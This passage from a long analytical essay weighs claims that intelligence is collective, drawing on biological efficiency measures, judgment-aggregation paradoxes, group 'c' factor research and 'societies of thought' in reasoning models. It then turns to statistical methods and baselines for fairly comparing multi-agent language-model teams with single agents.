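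Chis-Ciure and Levin try to make the idea testable by measuring how efficiently a system searches for a goal:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk, and τ_agent is the average cost for the system being measured. If an amoeba reaches food in 25 steps and a random walk takes 5,000, the ratio is 200 and K is 2.3. Each further unit of K means a tenfold gain. Their models of an amoeba following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head give gains from about two-hundredfold to a sextillionfold, or K values of roughly 2.3 to 21.

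Measuring degree is better than arguing over labels, but a random walk is a very easy baseline to beat. Even a magnet sliding straight towards another magnet beats it. McMillen and Levin give the magnet as an example of something unintelligent, because it can't find its way round an obstacle, so a fair measurement of K has to include obstacles. The result also depends on how many possible states the researcher counts. If a model includes extra states that make a random walk take ten times as much effort but don't change the organism's route, K rises by one. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that the quality of K depends on its baseline.

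K also doesn't depend on whether a system is collective, so an ant colony and a single robot that searched equally well would get the same score. To learn what the interactions contribute, researchers have to remove or change them and see what happens, as they did with the tadpoles' pigment cells.

### One equation and two mechanisms

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, sees a "deep functional scale-invariance" in the way that cells build a body, an insect colony works and a person behaves. The objection is that very different things can fit the same description. A weight bouncing on a spring obeys

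m × d²x/dt² + c × dx/dt + k × x = 0,

where x is its distance from rest, m its mass, c the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. The electric charge q in a simple circuit obeys

L × d²q/dt² + R × dq/dt + q/C = 0.

These are the same equation with different letters, so solving one solves the other. Inductance L takes the place of mass, resistance R the place of friction, and 1/C, where C is the capacitance, the place of stiffness. But an engineer who wants to repair a faulty circuit still needs to know what it is made of, because oil can reduce friction but not electrical resistance.

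Falandays and colleagues accept this up to a point. They say that colonies, brains and cultures are not all the same, and they list differences such as how fast information travels and how much the members depend on one another. They can also point to cross-inhibition in bees, which researchers looked for because of models of the brain and then confirmed by experiment.

This is a good reason to share methods between fields, but a weaker reason to have one category of intelligence instead of two. Physicists, for example, teach springs and circuits together but still treat them as different things.

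### Minds made of people

As evidence from small groups, Falandays and colleagues cite the joint Simon task. In the ordinary version, one person presses a left button for a red circle and a right button for a blue one. People respond more slowly when the circle appears on the opposite side from the correct button. This delay remains when two people share the task, with one colour and one button each, even though the circle's side should no longer matter. Falandays and colleagues take this as a sign that people working together begin to process information as a single entity.

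In 2013, Thomas Dolk and colleagues found that people also showed the effect when sitting beside a waving toy cat, which had no task to share. A simpler explanation is that anything noticeable beside people may lead them to think of their own button as the left or right one. The effect therefore isn't good evidence that two minds have merged.

The philosopher Robert Rupert raises a broader objection in *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014). If the members' thoughts and the messages between them already explain what a group does, adding a group mind explains nothing more. The usual reply is that this argument would also eliminate the person, since neurons and the signals between them might explain everything the person does. Rupert's side answers that we have good independent reasons to believe in people's thoughts and fewer to believe in the thoughts of committees. However, Falandays and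 colleagues can make their case without group minds, using only group behaviour that is easier to explain through interactions, such as jazz musicians adjusting to one another in ways nobody planned.

The cultural argument is that hardly anyone learns alone. Even a self-taught guitarist needs a guitar, and generations of woodworkers developed the methods for making one. This convincingly explains where abilities come from, but a guitarist who has learned from thousands of others can still work out a tune alone. "Individual intelligence" is a reasonable name for this, even though the guitarist's ability has a collective history.

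Evolution is the hardest case to fit into this argument. A population can resemble a group of searchers, with each variant trying a different solution, and the geneticist Sewall Wright thought that partly separated populations would search best. But natural selection often favours traits that are bad for the population. Trees in a forest use a great deal of wood to grow taller than their neighbours, although they would all get as much light if they all stayed short. Growing tall is adaptive for a tree surrounded by rivals but wasteful for the forest, so it doesn't meet the condition that behaviour be adaptive for the group.

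### What would follow for AI

The claim's consequences for AI depend on whether the parts of a collective have to be agents. If interacting parts are enough, an ordinary neural network is already as collective as a team of language models, so the claim gives engineers no reason to prefer the team. If the parts have to be agents, present networks don't qualify. McMillen and Levin write that engineers mostly work with passive materials in which competence exists at only one scale, whereas living things have it at many. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) go further in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, arguing that any agency a machine appears to have comes from the people who made it.

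Falandays and colleagues cite several successful methods as signs that collective thinking helps AI. Some combine the outputs of many classifiers, and others train two networks against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to detect them. Google DeepMind's *No agent is an island* (2023) adds that populations of agents helped AI master complex games such as Capture the Flag and StarCraft II. These successes support particular ways of arranging and training programs, and engineers could value these methods without believing that all intelligence is collective.

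It also matters when the group does its work. NEXT Conference's *Rethinking intelligence* (2025) calls language models a kind of superintelligence because they learn from the output of huge numbers of people. But those people don't interact while the model answers a question, so they can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Some models simulate a debate before they answer, but whether that amounts to a group has to be tested, because defining all intelligence as collective doesn't establish it.

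The claim doesn't imply that adding agents will improve a system, since a committee that performs badly is also a collection of interacting parts. Falandays and colleagues themselves report that the benefits of larger groups depend heavily on who is connected to whom, and that cultures seem to accumulate the most innovations when their members are only partly connected. Full connection also requires many more links as a group grows, from 10 for five agents to 1,225 for fifty. Leonard and the ecologist Simon Levin note that a central controller can do best when it has all the information and the problem is small enough to solve. An engineer deciding between one agent and fifty therefore has to compare their results and costs on the task, even if all intelligence is collective.

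## How to tell one intelligence from a group of them

Comparing one agent with fifty requires counting them, which isn't always easy. Cellular slime moulds spend part of their lives as single cells, living and reproducing separately. At other times, unrelated cells gather into what looks like one multicellular organism, and many of them stop reproducing. Falandays and colleagues conclude from cases like this that individuality is a matter of degree and depends on how much the parts rely on one another.

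Reliance is only one way to draw the line. People who call something one intelligence, or several, seem to have at least five criteria in mind:

- Dependence is how much a part's behaviour changes when the other parts change or disappear.
- Goals conflict if a part can gain from something that makes the whole do worse.
- A part works alone if it can still do the whole's task, even badly, without the others.
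- Parts share memory if each can use what any other has learned without waiting for a message.
- The whole has consistent views if everything it accepts could be true at once, and it also accepts whatever follows from those views.

High dependence, shared memory and consistent views suggest one intelligence, while conflicting goals and parts that work alone suggest several. Researchers have tried to put a number on dependence. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* takes a measure from the study of consciousness, which compares a system as a whole with its parts taken separately, and applies it to 68 groups of four people working on online tasks. The ratings below are rougher, and they are judgments, not measurements:

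| System (parts) | Dependence | Conflicting goals | Parts work alone | Shared memory | Consistent views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium (molecules) | High | Rare | No | Yes | Has no views |
| Brain (neurons) | High | Rare | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Ant colony (ants) | Medium | Some | Partly | Partly, in scent trails | Has no views |
| Company (staff) | Medium | Common | Partly | Partly, in records | If somebody checks |
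| Human swarm (people) | High, but brief | Possible | Yes | Only the puck | Not guaranteed |
| Ensemble of classifiers | None once trained | No | Yes | No | Not guaranteed |
| One language model (layers) | High | No clear case | No | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Team of copies of that model | Set by the designer | If instructions differ | Yes | Same training, separate conversations | Not guaranteed |

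The brain and the ensemble are easy to classify. A brain looks like one intelligence on every criterion, and an ensemble, in which separately trained programs vote on how to label something, looks like a group on most of them. A bacterium also looks like one intelligence, except that some stretches of its DNA can copy themselves in ways that harm the cell.

The team of copies is the hardest to count. Each copy can do the job alone, so by that criterion fifty copies are fifty agents. But they share their training and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 1/r limit means that averaging any number of their answers reduces error no more than averaging the answers of two independent judges. At that correlation, the team can still do fifty tasks at once, but as a source of second opinions it counts as fewer than two agents.

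### Three judges and an inconsistent court

A group can hold inconsistent views even if every member's views are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

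| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge can apply the law correctly, yet the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant isn't liable.

The members can even reject a conclusion unanimously while a majority accepts each of its premises. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think the loss of pay is bearable. All three vote against the purchase because each rejects a different premise.

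The problem needn't be rare. If three judges answered the first two questions at random, the court would contradict itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. For a very large court, the figure approaches 25%, because there would be majorities for both premises a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges would accept both.

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve this. If a rule has to work for any combination of consistent individual views, and treat all members alike and all questions alike, it can't guarantee that the group will take a position on every question, avoid contradictions and accept what follows from its own views.

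The court example shows why. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant isn't liable" are each supported by two of the three judges. Under a rule that treats all judges alike and all questions alike, the court must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent, and rejecting them all commits the court to saying that there was no contract and no breach, but that the defendant is liable anyway.

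So a group has to give something up. It can let one person settle contradictions, which treats members unequally. It can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which treats questions unequally. Or it can accept a statement only if more than two-thirds of the members do. If the group accepts three linked statements under this rule, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. But a court of three would need unanimity, so it could not decide any of the statements in this case.

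The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose 25 judges each have a 60% chance of being right on each premise, independently, and the defendant is liable. Voting on the premises finds the defendant liable about 72% of the time, while voting directly on liability does so only about 7% of the time, because a judge must get both premises right to vote for liability. If there was a contract but no breach, voting on the premises wrongly finds the defendant liable about 13% of the time, and voting on liability almost never does. The same choice arises when a human swarm or a team of language models settles linked questions one by one.

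### Whether a group has views of its own

Not every group can have views. List points out in *Collective Wisdom* that a random crowd of pedestrians isn't an agent because, unlike an expert panel or a court, it has no procedure for forming a joint judgment.

List and Pettit drew a stronger conclusion in *Group Agency* (2011). As Flanagan (2017) reconstructs their argument in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, we treat some groups as rational agents, but no simple rule for combining members' views guarantees rational results, so some of a group agent's attitudes are not a systematic function of its members' attitudes. A group might, for example, take a straw vote, notice a contradiction and then discuss which of its positions to drop. List and Pettit don't think this requires a separate group mind, and they accept that a group's agency depends entirely on how its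 members are organised and what they do.

Flanagan accepts the mathematics but draws the opposite conclusion. We can find out what a person thinks by asking, without knowing anything about the person's neurons. A group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson has to know how the members' votes turn into the group's position. Any group intention we can identify must therefore follow from a rule. Because rules sometimes produce contradictions, Flanagan drops the assumption that group agents are fully rational.

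Legal practice supports him. Courts commonly decide by counting votes on the outcome, even when the judges' published reasons, taken together, support the opposite result, and people still treat the decision as the court's. In a 1949 US Supreme Court dissent, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

Flanagan's argument is weaker for groups that act without voting. An observer can follow a bee swarm to see which tree it has chosen, without knowing anything about quorums. Flanagan could fairly reply that choosing a tree isn't the same as having an intention based on reasons, but then his argument covers only groups that state their positions.

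The two sides also disagree less than the word "irreducible" suggests. When the court deduces liability from its votes on the premises, its verdict differs from what most judges think about liability, yet anyone who knows all the votes and the procedure can work out the verdict. The discursive dilemma is therefore good evidence that we can't infer a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question, but it isn't evidence of anything beyond the members and their procedure.

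### Whether groups have a general ability

Psychologists treat a person's intelligence as one thing for a different reason. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, accounts for much of this pattern. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor, which they called *c*, in groups.

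In two studies, 699 people worked in groups, with 40 groups of three in one study and 152 groups of two to five in the other. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In a factor analysis of the scores, the first factor explained 43% of the variation in one study and 44% in the other, compared with 18% and 20% for the next factor. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually explains 30% to 50%.

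These percentages should be compared with what unrelated tasks would produce. With five tasks, the first factor explains at least 20% of the variance even if the tasks have nothing in common. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first factor would explain (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%. So 43% is about what modest correlations between the tasks would produce.

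The members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with *c* (0.15). Groups had higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and if a few people didn't dominate the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. A group's *c* also predicted how well it would later play checkers against a computer (0.52) or design a building (0.28).

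Critics have disputed both the factor and its independence from individual intelligence. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor behind performance on a wide range of group tasks. Credé argues in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) that teams are too complex for one factor to explain, and that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

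Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 106 groups and found a general factor, but they reported that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%.

Differences in method may explain part of this gap. Bates and Gupta used more tasks that resemble standard IQ tests, and part of their analysis used a statistical model that separates shared ability from the noise in each task. Random grouping also makes the effect of IQ harder to detect, because group averages vary less than individual scores. Individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the averages of random groups of three have one of 8.7.

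The results also vary with who did the research. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. They count Bates and Gupta's study as a partial failure because it attributed the factor to individual intelligence. Some independent studies also used unproven tasks. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow summarises a study of 86 online groups that each did three tasks. The first factor explained 42% of the variance, almost as much as in Woolley's studies, but with only three tasks it would explain at least 33% in any case.

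Across eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found that *c* correlated on average 0.26 with performance on a later task. In the five samples that also measured IQ, the members' average IQ correlated only 0.06 with performance. These results favour *c*, but nearly all the data came from Woolley's team, and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Three earlier and broader meta-analyses had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance. So it isn't clear that an employer would learn more by testing the team than by testing its members.

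The largest analysis, Riedl and colleagues' *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), came from Woolley's side of the debate. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of that factor was how well a group worked together. Individual skill came second, ahead of the group's composition, so the analysis gives individual ability a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

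In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a data set of the same size and found that a hierarchy with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the alternatives. If so, two groups with the same overall score could have different strengths. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a study of pairs, gives most weight to cognitive ability and confidence, and less to social sensitivity. It also criticises the eyes test because many people score too near the top for the test to distinguish them well.

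Groups probably differ in a fairly general ability, at least on tasks with clear answers, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from anything besides the members' own abilities. Even a strong *c* factor wouldn't make a group one intelligence, because three clever people who had never met would also do well as a "group" on most tasks if an organiser averaged their answers.

### Voices inside one language model

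In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for a group inside a single model. Their co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that intelligence grows through mergers. The team compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, with models from the same families that lack this training.

The models worked through 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted signs of conversation in the working, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective or a reconciliation of opposing views. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the working, DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. Gemini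 also estimated the number of distinct voices, and found five in the working for one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could count the speakers in 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and it matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether Gemini would find several voices in the notes of one person who argues with herself, which is the case that matters here.

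Kim and colleagues also altered the internal activity of a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that splits this activity into 32,768 features, one of which is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. Strengthening that feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

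This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational feature helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random unrelated one. "Oh!" may work mainly by interrupting an unproductive line of thought. The altered model checked its results more often, but in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain.

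In a third experiment, they trained a small model on the same type of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It began to question itself and voice conflicting ideas, though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Before this training, they also had some models learn from example dialogues and others from monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps, the models that had seen dialogues were right about 38% of the time and the others 28%. In another family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The dialogues probably contained more second thoughts than the monologues, so a fairer comparison would include monologues in which the speaker corrects itself.

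Kim and colleagues choose "not to take sides" on whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. By most of the five criteria, they are one agent. The same network generates each voice from everything the others have written, so the voices depend on one another completely and share all their memory. They disagree, but no voice gains anything if the final answer is wrong. No voice can continue without the model.

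The best argument for counting several agents is that one model with several voices isn't so different from a team of copies. If each voice gets its own copy of the model and its own private notes, the sceptic becomes a separate agent by several of the criteria. An experimenter could make that change, keep the total computation the same and compare the answers. Private notes might help, because a copy that hasn't read the first voice's mistake can't be misled by it, but they might also hurt, because the copy can't build on the first voice's good ideas.

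## How evaluation changes when the system tested is a group

Giving each voice its own copy of the model would change the system without changing the model, so a model's name doesn't fully identify what a test measured. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) had teams of language-model agents craft objects in the video game Minecraft. Teams succeeded 17% of the time when their agents worked separately, and 35% of the time when the same models had an orchestrator and could also message one another.

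### What a test has to specify

The number of members in a group is easy to report, but it can overstate how many take part. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that shared a computing budget, with each agent working for a different researcher. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, 66% ever did anything in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. That works out to about 2.6 active agents in a team of four and 1.6 in a team of sixteen.

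The mix of members matters because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". Copies that started at different times, or with different information, might have behaved less alike.

A description of the group also has to cover who can see or message whom, and what any coordinator may do. Kim, Gu and colleagues list how an orchestrator combines the agents' work, whether it can overrule them, whether it keeps a memory between rounds and when it stops.

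A group's score can depend on what happens when it runs out of time. Suppose a human swarm answers 90 of 100 questions, 63 of them correctly, and runs out of time on the other 10. Its accuracy is 63% if timeouts count as errors and 70% if they are excluded. The score may change again if the group can retry the questions it didn't finish.

Finally, a fair comparison gives the group and the individual the same total time or computation. Twenty-five fans who discuss a game for five minutes spend just over two hours in total, so they can fairly be compared with one fan who has two hours to read about the game. For language models, the usual measure is tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

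### What carries over from single-agent tests

Much of ordinary testing needs no change. Accuracy and the Brier score work the same way for one forecaster as for a thousand. Testers still need to hide from graders which system gave each answer, run the system more than once, and report what it cost.

Tests of groups still need questions whose answers the system hasn't memorized and can't look up. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) first asked language models for the dates of historical events and the ages of celebrities, as researchers often do with human crowds. The models had memorized the answers or searched for them, so Brenne and Meske switched to harder estimates.

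In a report on the risks of multi-agent systems, the Gradient Institute recommends simulations, suitable baselines, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and staged tests that gradually increase the possible harm. All of these are also used to evaluate single agents.

Good results for each member don't guarantee a good result for the group. One compromise is to test a single live model among scripted peers, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) does. Researchers can compare the model's answers with those it gives alone and attribute the difference to the peers. But because the peers' answers are fixed, the test can't show whether a live group would correct a mistake or spread it.

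### Six baselines

A group can beat one rival and lose to another, and each comparison answers a different question. The baselines below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Average member | Asking the group is better than asking a member at random |
| Vote or mean of separate answers | The method does more than combine what members already thought |
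| Best member, chosen in advance | Asking the group is better than asking its apparent expert |
| Plain discussion for the same time | The special method adds something to ordinary talk |
| Same structure without AI messengers | The messengers add something to small rooms |
| One strong model with the whole budget | The group is worth its cost when a model could do the job |

How hard each baseline is to beat depends on the task. On an anagram, a plain discussion is much harder to beat than a vote, and if a panel has one outstanding expert, that expert may be harder to beat than either.

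To compare a group with its best member, researchers have to choose that member in advance, because the top scorer in any test is partly lucky. Suppose 25 equally skilled fans each have a 52% chance of picking the right side in each of 50 games, and their errors are independent. The luckiest will typically get about 33 right, or 66%, which is more than the conversational swarm's 62% in the basketball study. Comparing a group with that fan would be unfair to the group, so researchers should pick the expert using earlier games and score both on later ones.

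A baseline without messaging is worth running because messages can make agents perform worse, which a study of only the messaging team would miss. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, each agent tried to get an urgent patient an appointment at a fully booked clinic. Agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message one another and 81.0% when they couldn't. Both groups could read shared notes about the patients.

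A single strong model can use the group's budget to think for longer, or to answer many times and take a vote among its answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite research by Smit and colleagues in which debates among agents didn't reliably beat voting methods like this.

The single model that a group is compared with should also have all the group's information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. When privacy or rivalry prevents the facts from being pooled, no single agent can have them all, so the group has to be compared with other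 ways of sharing information.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a group is really right 62% of the time on bets where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the group is only guessing. The number of forecasts they need is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

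where p₀ is the baseline's accuracy and p₁ the group's. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 cut off the top 5% and the top 20% of a normal distribution. Here the formula gives [(0.822 + 0.409) / 0.12]², or about 105. With 50 forecasts, as in the basketball study, a group this good would pass the test only about 44% of the time.

Harder baselines need far more data, even if the researchers know the baseline's accuracy exactly:

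| Baseline for a group that is right 62% of the time | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| Guessing, 50% | about 105 |
| Average fan, 52% | about 150 |
| Vote among the fans, if it is right 58% of the time | about 930 |

Scoring the group and the vote on the same games reduces the number of games needed to detect a difference. If they pick the same side in nine games out of ten, only the games where they disagree can show which is more accurate. To be four percentage points more accurate overall, the group must be right in seven of every ten disagreements. Detecting that takes about 37 disagreements, or roughly 370 games.

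Forecasts from one group also provide less evidence than the same number of forecasts from many groups if the same people keep making the same kind of mistake. Suppose ten groups make ten forecasts each, and any two results from the same group have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated judges, the 100 forecasts then provide about as much evidence as 53 independent ones. Adding people to a group doesn't solve this, as the single jar of gumballs showed.

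Researchers must also decide in advance which forecasts to count. A group that is only guessing has a 5% chance of passing a test on any one set of games. If a researcher checks ten separate sets, such as weekend games or games with a clear favourite, the group will pass on at least one about 40% of the time. If the sets overlap, the chance is lower but still above 5%.

It was still reasonable for the basketball researchers to examine the games with the most conversation, because busy discussions could plausibly give better forecasts. They could write down a cut-off for the amount of conversation now and test it on next season's games.

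### Teams and single agents on the same budget

The broadest comparison of AI teams with single agents is the one by Kim, Gu and colleagues. They tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team with up to four agents. In all, they tested 260 combinations, with the same tools and instructions for each. A single agent got proportionally more reasoning steps to make up for working alone. Average success rates were:

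| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another checks the news and a third looks at its operations. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the last. An orchestrator would send one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost at once. Exchanging messages used up effort that the agents needed for planning.

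Across all tasks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Gains on the finance tasks offset losses elsewhere. Without the finance tasks, teams did about 15% worse than single agents on average. Counting only the best kind of team for each task overstates the benefit of teams, because the best kind is chosen after the scores are known.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The general pattern has statistical support, but the 45% figure is uncertain because they divide one estimate by another, and the first, the effect of adding agents, is indistinguishable from zero. In their table, the best teams still gained slightly on office work, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

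Some of the smaller differences mean little. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so the gap between one agent and the best team at fixing software is about two tasks in 160. The figure of 17.2 for how much agents working separately amplify errors measures extra computation caused by poor coordination, not the failure rate. Such teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

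The budgets may not have been equal either. The paper describes them as matched, but it also reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. If teams did use more, their losses are more convincing and their gains less so.

Programming tests also suggest that two agents aren't always better than one. In *CooperBench*, a test on real software projects, agents succeeded 30% less often on average when they worked together than when they worked alone. The gap was larger for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary on the documentation site Mintlify. Pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. The pairs spent up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicts between their code but didn't reduce failures.

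The problem persists in newer models. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving every researcher achieved 64%. The agents in each team served different users, so their task was harder than that of a team with one goal.

At the clinic, instructing Opus 5 agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on whatever they heard and book before ending a call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent that handled every caller had a success rate of 84.3%. A fair comparison would give that agent the same instructions, since they may improve its work too.

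A test can also overstate a team's advantage if the team is given a different task from the agents it is compared with. Anthropic asked 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, share tips on a forum and check one another's findings. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about three times as many per token as agents working independently, which found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the team's discoveries lay elsewhere. Within the core, the two methods found flaws at similar rates. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so an organisation might want to use both.

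### A thousand agents

These comparisons used at most a few dozen agents, but companies now run far larger teams. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days using about six billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents then produced the proof again in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

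This shows that a thousand agents can finish a hard project together without a researcher steering them. It's unclear how much the extra agents contributed, because the second team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 smaller results that the first team had proved. To find out, Anthropic could give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model and starting material.

Such a test would need to count the runs that fail. Zhang and colleagues write that more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this. The agents' abilities hadn't changed, so a test of a team also measures the computers and software around it.

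At this scale, it makes sense to compare a team with a single agent on time as well as at equal computation. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would take about 230 days to write two billion tokens. A team that used somewhat more computation could be the better choice if someone needs the result within a week.

Token use per agent can be a poor guide to the right team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew, and the customer pays for the total. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes a more useful measure, performance relative to the resources used, which evaluators can also use to judge whether adding an agent would improve performance enough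 to justify the extra resources.

### Crowds of language models

Agents can also answer separately, like the potato guessers, without dividing up a job or talking to one another. Brenne and Meske asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight questions, such as how many units of blood people donate each day and what an unnamed company's shares would cost the following year. They used 960 prompts to form a crowd of 30 answers from each model and a mixed crowd with ten answers from each of the three.

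In 31 of 32 comparisons, the error of the crowd's average answer was smaller than the average error of its individual answers, and in the other the two were equal. But the first can never be larger than the second, and they are equal only when every answer misses in the same direction. Claude's 30 estimates of one share price must have done this, and asking the same model again couldn't correct it.

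A harder test is whether the mixed crowd beats a crowd from one model. It had the lowest error on only three of the eight questions. However, nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best on each of the other five. Someone who had to pick one crowd for every question would have faced these average errors, calculated from Brenne and Meske's figures:

| Crowd | All eight questions | Without the subway question |
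|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 30% |
| All three models | 22% | 15% |

The mixed crowd does best overall because it had a smaller error on one question, the cost of rebuilding New York's subway, where Gemini's average was about five times too high. Without that question, Gemini does best. Mixing models therefore seems useful for limiting the effect of one model's worst mistakes, but eight questions are too few to show that it is usually more accurate.

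Language models may gain more from discussing their estimates than from averaging them or seeing one another's numbers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs, in which the jar held between 38 and 589 disks. The answers they agreed on were more accurate than the average of their first answers, and more accurate than new estimates by models that saw only one another's numbers. The second comparison separates the effect of exchanging reasons from the effect of seeing other answers.

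The reported p-value, about 3 in 10⁷⁹, greatly overstates the certainty of the result. The test compared results generated by repeatedly resampling the same data, so drawing more resamples lowers the p-value even when no photographs are added. Discussion also uses more tokens than answering once, so a fair comparison would use the same number of tokens to generate more separate answers.

### Biases that appear only in groups

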